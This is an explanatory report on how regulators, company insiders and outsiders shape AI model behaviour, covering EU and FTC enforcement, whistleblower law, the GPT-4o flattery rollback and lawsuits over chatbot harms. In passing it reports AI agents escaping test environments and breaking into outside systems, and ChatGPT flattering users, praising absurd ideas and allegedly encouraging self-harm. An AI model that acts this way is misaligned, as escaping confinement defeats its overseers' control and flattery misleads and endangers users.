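The European Commission moved faster than New York City. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk got extra questions.

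The Commission followed the requests with a threat on 11 September, after several incidents in which AI agents had got out of control. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. A company that sells across Europe has to take this threat more seriously than a $1 million fine, because losing the European market could cost it billions.

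Questions and threats do not change a model by themselves, however, and the Commission has few people to follow them up. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It has dozens of companies to cover and hardly more than one person for each, so it will have to test only a few models closely and accept most other answers without checking them.

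National authorities, which will enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems such as hiring software, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission has, however, opened separate channels for complaints from the public, reports from whistleblowers, and objections from companies that build on someone else's model. New York's helpline would have worked better with similar channels.

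### An older power: the Federal Trade Commission

Governments can also investigate AI companies under laws not written for AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a 1930s ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry begun that summer, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

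Under SB 53, California sees only what a company chooses to write, but the FTC can subpoena the internal emails and test results behind it. SB 53 also gives the FTC more public statements to check. If a company advertised that it monitors its AI agents around the clock, and the FTC found from subpoenaed logs that nobody was watching at weekends, the agency wouldn't need a law on frontier models to bring a case.

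This power also has gaps. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first case of deception. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company later breaks it. Because the law protects consumers, it may not cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally and has told customers nothing about. Still, Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. That suggests an old statute can put pressure on a developer, though an investigation doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

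### Products that never arrived

Regulation can also stop companies from offering things people want. The best-studied case is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. It estimated that the law reduces the value consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

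That is a large loss, but the estimate doesn't subtract the harm the apps did. The researchers inferred an app's value from how much people used it, and people may use a torch app without knowing that it sells their location. When such an app disappears, the estimate records a loss to its users but no gain in their privacy. Many of the other apps that left probably had few users. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody knows beforehand which will turn out to be good, and halving their number probably prevented some successes.

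The best figures for AI models come from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the United States, 11% of the releases were late or unavailable in the EU, and 7% in the UK. GovAI counted 68 such cases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. It used public sources, so these attributions rely partly on the companies' own explanations, and a company may prefer to blame regulation rather than admit that its product wasn't ready.

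Most of these delays look modest. The EU waited for the world's highest-ranked model only for 71 days in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus was available to European developers but not yet on the consumer website. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model came late to the EU or UK. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, but this is an early result. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the period studied, and the Commission couldn't enforce them until after that period ended.

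Whether a missing product is a loss depends on what it would have done. A European student who waited 71 days for a better tutor lost something useful. If a company needed the delay to stop using people's private photographs without a legal basis, those people gained from it, though users still went without the model. The EU's ban is meant to remove apps that make fake nude images of classmates, so a study that counted their disappearance as a harm of regulation would mistake a benefit for a harm.

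New York's hiring law produced cases that are harder to classify. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using the software for jobs in the city to comply with the law. Others backed away from such tools even though nobody was enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. These cases are the clearest sign that Local Law 144 changed anyone's behaviour, but the change may not have helped applicants. Whether they gained or lost depends on whether the software was more or less biased than the recruiters who replaced it. Nobody has the figures to compare the two, because the law doesn't require bias audits of recruiters.

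### Who limits the regulator

A different objection is that officials may misuse their power over AI companies. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) argues that the government's power to sanction these companies has few clear limits and that this endangers constitutionally protected expression. If an official disliked a chatbot's answers about politicians, an agency could open an inquiry into the model's "safety", and the company might change the answers to end the inquiry. No judge would then rule on whether the agency had been entitled to ask. The ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices is broad enough to allow many such inquiries, and answering a subpoena is expensive even for a company that has done nothing wrong.

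In June, without a new vote in Congress, the executive branch issued an order that took Fable 5 offline, so the worry is more than hypothetical.

The best reply is that this is an argument for better laws. A government without an AI statute still has export controls, subpoenas and contracts, and it can use them with little warning. A statute can define what officials may demand and what they must prove. Under SB 53, the attorney general has to go to court, fines are capped, and the state can't tell a developer what its model should write. Doing without oversight, which Newsom compared to leaving "the fox to guard the henhouse", also has consequences, because each company then judges its own safety.

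This reply works well for disclosure laws but less well for the shutdown power that Newsom now wants, or for a European recall. An emergency power is useful only if officials can act before a court has heard both sides, and that also makes it easy to abuse. Legislators could reduce the danger by requiring officials to publish their reasons, making each order expire after a few days, and giving the company a hearing within that time. The power seems worth having, with those limits, to stop a model that is breaking into other people's computers. Londoño's objection is a good reason to vote against any version that lacks them.

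### Counting compliance and counting harm

Even if every employer in New York had posted an audit and every developer had fully answered the Commission's questions, we still wouldn't know whether anyone was safer. To find out whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination, researchers would have to compare who got hired before and after the law, at employers that used the software and at similar employers that didn't. They can't, because they don't know which employers used the software. *Null Compliance* concludes that it is impossible to know whether the law is reducing or increasing discrimination.

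The disasters that SB 53 addresses are rare, so it is hard to tell whether the law prevents them. If one could be expected every 20 years and a law halved the risk, the chance of a decade without one would rise from about 61% to about 78%. A decade without a disaster would therefore be likely with or without the law, and would be only weak evidence that it worked.

Smaller incidents are more common. The Governor of California refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. But a stricter reporting law makes companies report more incidents, so the official count can rise even if fewer incidents occur. To measure how many occur, someone other than the company would have to examine a random sample of its test runs, using the same method every year.

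## Employees, executives and small teams inside AI companies

Insiders usually learn of a problem with a model before any regulator does. They can design the model's behaviour, decide whether to release it, speak up against a decision they think is wrong, or leave. These options differ mainly in how many other people have to act before the product changes. An employee who writes a sentence in a behaviour specification needs the help of a few colleagues to get it into training, while a resignation changes the product only if someone who still has power responds to it.

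### The people who write the specification

According to the acknowledgements in *Claude's Constitution*, Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the document. Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, wrote significant parts of many sections, and Chris Olah drafted most of the material on Claude's nature and psychology. Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky helped set the document's direction, and many others commented on drafts.

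It is harder to count the people who wrote OpenAI's Model Spec. John Schulman, a co-founder, and Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, worked on the first version, published in May 2024. Schulman left three months later, and other staff have revised the document several times since. In 2025 OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and adopted some of the changes they favoured. But a small group of employees still decides what goes in, and by spring 2025 about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

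A new sentence in Claude's constitution affects users only if executives accept it, colleagues turn it into training examples, and the training works. Most of this happens within a few teams, so a designer needs less outside help than other insiders do. But the wording is only part of what matters. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments with advice on ethical dilemmas, most of the improvement came from one extra round of rewriting. Whoever thought of that step probably did more to improve Claude's conduct than most edits to the constitution could.

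### When testers' unease lost to good numbers

Someone with authority over a release can change what the public gets by blocking it, but it is hard to know when to do so. OpenAI got this wrong in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The case is well documented because OpenAI published a frank account within days.

OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like being agreed with, and the company later concluded that the new reward had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The updated model did well in automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off but didn't identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, although its Model Spec already contained a rule against it.

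The people in charge weighed good measurements against misgivings that nobody could quantify, and decided to launch. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas and applauding someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to make it less flattering, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its account of the episode, OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call".

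The decision-makers had heard the testers' concerns, but no rule let a vague worry delay a launch. OpenAI then adopted one, saying it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was people's impressions. This may be the most useful result of the episode, because a tester can now cite the rule instead of having to persuade the decision-makers.

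Testers are probably also uneasy about some updates that turn out fine. If they complained about nine good updates for every bad one, always heeding them would delay nine improvements to stop one mistake. That still looks worthwhile for a chatbot's personality, because a week's delay does users little harm. It would be harder to justify for a model that helps doctors read scans, because each week of delay could harm patients too.

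### Google and Project Maven

Employees who can't block a decision can object to it. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's work on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme for which Google was supplying software to recognise objects in drone footage. About a dozen employees resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. It also published AI principles, which included a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

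The protest succeeded without any law. Google probably needed its engineers, who could easily find work elsewhere, more than it needed a contract that was small by its standards. To change the product, the executives only had to decide that keeping the customer wasn't worth the quarrel.

The same fact made the result fragile. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and the senior executive James Manyika justified the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. The staff's bargaining position had also weakened. Google had announced about 12,000 job cuts in 2023, and in 2024 it dismissed around 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, saying they had disrupted work. The promise had lasted more than six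 and a half years, a real achievement for a petition, but Google could end it on its own.

The Maven protest also bound only one company. Staff at rival firms have since tried to address this weakness. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a letter urging limits on military AI, which employees signed while their companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The signatories accused officials of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". They hoped that signing together would let each group of employees know where the other stood.

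### Pacing the Frontier

The largest letter of this kind appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading developers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work.

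The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause later, with a third party to support it. A government could check that every company was slowing down at once, which the companies cannot check for themselves.

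*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the number of people who signed on the first day, and the total soon passed 1,200. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Several people who had shaped the models' specifications also signed, including Kaplan, Olah, Carlsmith and Schulman. The signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to figures quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz). These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn, but support was clearly concentrated at Anthropic and among senior people.

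OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace the development of frontier models, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. He had also discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

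These endorsements make the letter harder to classify. An employee who signs something the chief executive has already signed isn't taking much of a stand against the company, and the letter can look like ordinary lobbying. But unlike a company statement, it could show each signatory how many people at rival companies shared the worry, and that those people could see this too. Schulman wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

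The letter needed mild language to win such wide support. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that it was "softpedaling" a risk that some experts think more likely than not to destroy civilisation. Mowshowitz agreed that it understated the danger but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because people could sign without sharing a particular view of the risk. Such ambiguity seems right for a request to prepare, but it would be a poor basis for an actual slowdown, because people who agreed only on vague words would start to disagree once somebody had to decide how much to slow down and for how long.

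The US government's public statements that September were mostly discouraging. After Amodei and other chief executives had themselves called for a slowdown, Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that a company that believed its technology was unsafe could just stop and didn't need anyone to force it (Ifeng, 2026, *白宫反问AI公司*, relaying Business Insider). That is a fair reply to a company that thinks its own product is too dangerous to build, but it doesn't answer the signatories, who had said that competition kept each company from slowing down alone.

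On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. It is hard to credit the letter with the order or the accord, because the two months in between brought other pressure, including the chief executives' appeals and a resignation that 100 million people may have read about.

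### What speaking can cost

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had their employers' approval, but 267 of the 1,134 were still anonymous in a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day. Some may just have wanted to avoid attention online. But if nearly a quarter preferred to stay anonymous when the chief executive had signed, probably few would be willing to contradict the chief executive by name.

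Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused. He stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That is about twice the most that a company worth hundreds of billions can be fined for a violation of SB 53. OpenAI released former staff from the promise after journalists reported on the agreements, but Kokotajlo couldn't have known that it would when he refused to sign.

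In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Hill reported that six of the 13 stayed anonymous. The signatories wrote that as long as governments did not oversee the companies effectively, insiders were "among the few people who can hold them accountable". They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes and other violations, while most of the dangers that worried them were legal.

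Dismissal is a cruder threat, and harder to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a planned product launch and raised concerns about child safety in the preceding weeks. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She denies discriminating against him. Outsiders can't tell which account is correct. The timing fits retaliation, but a company can also have a genuine reason to dismiss someone who has recently complained. Sayidali and colleagues point out that employees who stay draw a lesson either way. The possibility that OpenAI punished the executive can be enough to deter an engineer who is wondering whether to object.

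### Which warnings the law protects

A whistleblower is an insider who reports a danger or wrongdoing to the authorities or the public. American law protects some whistleblowers from retaliation, industry by industry. The main rules written for AI are in California's SB 53 and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

| | California SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
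|---|---|---|
| Dangers an employee may report | Those arising from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security |
| Violations an employee may report | Breaches of SB 53 itself | Breaches of law more generally |
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | AI employees generally; a newer version adds contractors |

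Suppose a software engineer at an AI developer notices that an AI agent keeps getting into outside networks, and fears that it will shut down a hospital. She expects perhaps three deaths and $30 million in damage. California's protection for reporting dangers would probably not cover her, because the harm is far below the threshold. Her job might also exclude her, because it doesn't involve safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the law's narrow eligibility rules to late amendments. Under the federal bill she would have a good case, because the danger is serious and she can describe exactly how it would happen.

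The federal standard also looks better because employees seldom know how many people a fault could kill. Someone who must estimate a death toll before calling a regulator will often stay quiet. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has applied the "substantial and specific" test to government employees for decades, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

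Neither rule would be much help to someone with a general fear. If a researcher believes that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone, that danger is substantial but hardly specific. The law is much more useful to someone who has seen a particular test result and can tell an official which files to ask for.

Protection also depends on who has to prove what. In finance and aviation, federal law requires employees to show only that their report contributed to their dismissal. The employer then has to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Such a rule could matter more than the definition of danger in a dispute like the one in January, because the company holds most of the documents.

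The federal bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes in some form. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. On 17 November, Congress was still expected to take up the defence bill before the session ended, according to Mollenkamp (2026) in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. Negotiators can easily drop an amendment from such a bill. If they drop this one, and no other bill with these protections passes before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to start again.

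### Leaving, and being heard

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Within days the post had more than 100 million views.

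Coxon wasn't the first to say this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the episode with earlier departures. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 drew about a million views in two days. Both had led safety teams, while Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months.

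Lichtenberg's main explanation is timing. By September most Americans opposed new data centres near their homes, so an audience already existed for bad news about AI. He adds that attention to a claim brings it more attention, because people find a claim more plausible when they keep seeing it, whether or not it is true. If he is right, the enormous reach of Coxon's post is not evidence that Coxon was better informed than Leike, and people who resign in protest have little control over whether anybody listens.

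This time, politicians responded within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development, and a Labour MP in Britain proposed banning "out-of-control" models. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) credits the resignation with starting the new emphasis on AI reform. But none of these statements and proposals would change a model unless a legislature passed a law and the company obeyed it.

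Hallas also reports that David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated". Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) found that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, but giving up the Anthropic shares is evidence against Sacks' suggestion and makes Coxon's warning harder to dismiss as marketing.

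Coxon's evidence was thinner than the headlines implied. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. Several Anthropic safety researchers publicly backed his account, and one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. These statements are good evidence of what well-informed people fear, but they give a regulator nothing to inspect, as a leaked test report would.

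### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Almost everyone in these episodes had a colleague or rival who could have taken their place. The replaceability argument is that a person's effect is therefore only the difference between what they do and what their replacement would have done. In a famous 1973 example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. If only consequences matter, George should accept the job and work slowly. Williams thought it also matters that George would have to spend his working life on a project he thinks is wrong.

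The arithmetic is simple. Compare everything with an empty post. If a person adds *v*, a replacement would add *r*, and the chance that the company fills the post is *f*, then the person's effect is

*v* − *f* × *r*

Suppose a tester catches ten serious faults a year that would otherwise reach the public. If she left, the company would have a 90% chance of hiring someone who caught eight. On average, her presence therefore prevents 10 − 0.9 × 8, or 2.8, faults a year from reaching the public, far fewer than the ten she catches.

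This defeats many claims people make for individual action. An engineer who quietly leaves a team that makes models more capable probably slows it by a few weeks, because the leading developers have plenty of good applicants. One more ordinary signature on *Pacing the Frontier* would have changed very little. The argument also applies to whole companies. After Google dropped Project Maven, the Pentagon continued it with other contractors, including Palantir. The employees changed what Google did, but there is little sign that they reduced the military's use of AI.

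Design is a less clear case. OpenAI and Anthropic started with rather different specifications, which suggests that the authors mattered. OpenAI has since reorganised its specification around values and judgement, which is closer to Anthropic's approach. If different authors facing the same problem end up writing similar documents, each author matters less than the acknowledgements suggest, though a good early draft can still spare users a few years with a worse one.

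The argument is much weaker when the replacement would behave differently, and managers can choose one who will. A company that has just lost a tester who kept objecting may prefer one who doesn't. If the new tester catches only two faults, the first tester's effect rises to 8.2. So the people with the most reason to stay are often those whose judgement differs most from their colleagues', which is also why they find staying unpleasant. Most executives given the same numbers would probably have launched the GPT-4o update in April 2025, so one who refused would have made nearly all the difference. The same independence would also let a stubborn executive delay a good product for no good reason.

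Individuals can also have more effect when a decision is made faster than the company could replace them. A company may need three months to replace someone, but a release decision can take an afternoon, so the company can't replace the people taking part before the decision is made.

People most often overestimate how replaceable they are when they know a secret, because they may assume that someone else will reveal it. Imagine that ten employees know their company has hidden a dangerous test result, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of any nine reports it is only 37%, so the tenth raises the chance of disclosure by 63 percentage points if she reports it herself. If each of the others had a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance of disclosure without her would be 96%. Fear therefore makes each potential whistleblower less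 replaceable, because it makes the others less likely to speak. Modest legal protection could achieve a lot in this situation. If it raised each person's chance of reporting from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least one of the ten reports would rise from 40% to 65%.

Employees with unvested shares have a financial incentive to conclude that they should stay because a replacement would be worse. They can test that conclusion by writing down in advance what they would refuse to do, then asking after a year whether they have changed any of the company's decisions. If they haven't, they are probably doing about as much good as a replacement would.

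None of this helps an insider who has already persuaded the company. An executive who delays a dangerous model still faces a competitor that will release a similar one, just as George faced the other chemist. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were in this position, which is why they took their request to Washington despite having so much influence over their own companies.

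## Researchers, users, families and small teams outside AI companies

People outside an AI company can test its product in public, sue the company, stop using what it sells, or build something of their own with its models. The first three work only if the company responds, and outsiders can't edit its model's specification or object in the meeting that approves a launch.

### Naming companies in public tests

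In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The two standard sets of test photos were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned, so the researchers assembled a more balanced set from photos of members of parliament. The programs misjudged at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A company using an unbalanced set could easily miss this gap. If darker-skinned women made up 4% of the photos, a 34.7% error rate among them would add only 1.4 percentage points to the overall error rate.

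The researchers sent their results to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the maker of Face++, about seven weeks before the press named the companies. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on new versions of the three companies' software and added two other companies. The table gives the gap in error rates between the worst-served and best-served groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
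|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

The comparison lacks 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos. Amazon's gap might have been 50 points that year, in which case it had improved about as much as IBM's even though no one had named the company. A commentary in Communications of the ACM therefore points out that the follow-up doesn't prove the audit caused the improvements. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, and Microsoft described changes to its training data and testing, so the audit probably caused much of the improvement at those two companies. For Face++, the evidence is mostly that the improvement came after the audit.

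Outside testers also used a stricter measure than at least one company. IBM reported that its new version had an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the photos on which its program was at least 99% confident.

The improvements were real but narrow. A 2019 US government study tested programs on a different task, checking whether two photos show the same person, and found that some produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. To diversify its data, IBM collected photos from Flickr without asking the people in them. A more accurate face-analysis program is also not a good outcome for someone the police shouldn't be watching.

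Anthropic responded faster to Amazon's 2026 report on Fable 5, with a new classifier that blocks nearly all uses of the reported method. But a government order had given the company a much stronger reason to act than embarrassment. To isolate the effect of publicity, researchers would have to test ten companies, name five at random and retest all ten. That would mean keeping quiet about five products they knew to be faulty, which is hard to justify if the fault is dangerous.

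### From complaint to product change

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service whose users chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Character.AI announced new protections for minors the same week. In December, days after two Texas families sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead, including claims that treat the chatbot as a defective product. The judge declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

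The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI acknowledged that day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and said it would introduce parental controls, which it released on 29 September. A parent can link accounts with a teenager, set quiet hours, turn off features and sometimes receive a warning if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. But the teenager has to accept the link and can later remove it, so the controls work least well for a child determined to hide something.

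More families sued, and in February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raines' case among them. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases arose from GPT-4o and that one San Francisco court will handle them all before trial. A judge can then settle a dispute over evidence once instead of twelve times, which matters more to a family than to a company with a large legal budget.

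The rulings against OpenAI so far have mostly allowed cases to proceed. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, although OpenAI argued that the family was already suing in state court, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported. The ruling doesn't decide whether the chatbot contributed to the deaths. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) describes families who don't yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

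A woman said her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her, and that month a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until 6 May and give her lawyers his chat logs. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI said it had already suspended the account the day before she sued. The order therefore kept OpenAI from restoring the account but didn't cause the suspension.

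| Change | Connection to the lawsuits |
|---|---|
| Character.AI's model for teenagers, announced December 2024 | Probable. The announcement came within days of the Texas suit. |
| ChatGPT's parental controls, September 2025 | Strong. OpenAI promised them on the day the Raines sued. |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors, November 2025 | Partial. Regulators and senators were also pressing the company. |
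| Removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | Weak. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. |
| Lock on the alleged stalker's account, April 2026 | Certain for the duration of the lock, but OpenAI had already suspended the account. |

Even the strong connection, between the Raines' lawsuit and OpenAI's controls, leaves some doubt. OpenAI released the controls 34 days after the Raines sued, so quickly that it may have started work on them before the suit. The suit probably brought the release forward and may have made the controls stricter.

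It is much harder to tell whether any of these changes saved lives. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. Many of them would be in danger even if ChatGPT didn't exist, and some probably get help from it that they wouldn't ask of anyone else. A family that sues has to show what the chatbot added to a danger that may already have existed, and a settlement ends the case before a court decides that question. But with this many people involved, a small improvement in the model's answers could help more people than any payment to a plaintiff.

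### California's companion-chatbot law

California legislators introduced Senate Bill 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and Garcia campaigned for it. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. An operator must tell users they are talking to a machine if they could reasonably think otherwise. The operator must also maintain and publish a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images.

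SB 243 lets an injured person sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater, so a parent can go to court without waiting for a state official to act. This right to sue is unusual among California's AI laws. Under SB 53, for example, only the attorney general can seek penalties.

The law Newsom signed deserves little credit for the changes in the table. OpenAI released its parental controls two weeks before the signing, and the law requires neither such controls nor a ban on open-ended chats for minors. It mostly sets a minimum that a new or careless competitor must also meet. Its duty to remind minors depends on what the operator knows about a user's age, which is an obvious weakness because a company that checks ages carefully takes on more duties than one that avoids checking.

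State governments have since made similar accusations in court. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The complaints cite whistleblowers' warnings and guardrails that users can easily get around. Private plaintiffs filed five more suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). States have investigators and budgets that families lack. But a company can reduce its exposure to suits over safety claims either by making the product safer or by promising less.

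### Customers who leave and customers who complain

Users' complaints about flattery led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update within days in April 2025. That August, users pushed in roughly the opposite direction when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many protested that they missed the older model's warmth, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within about a day, Sam Altman said paying customers would get GPT-4o back.

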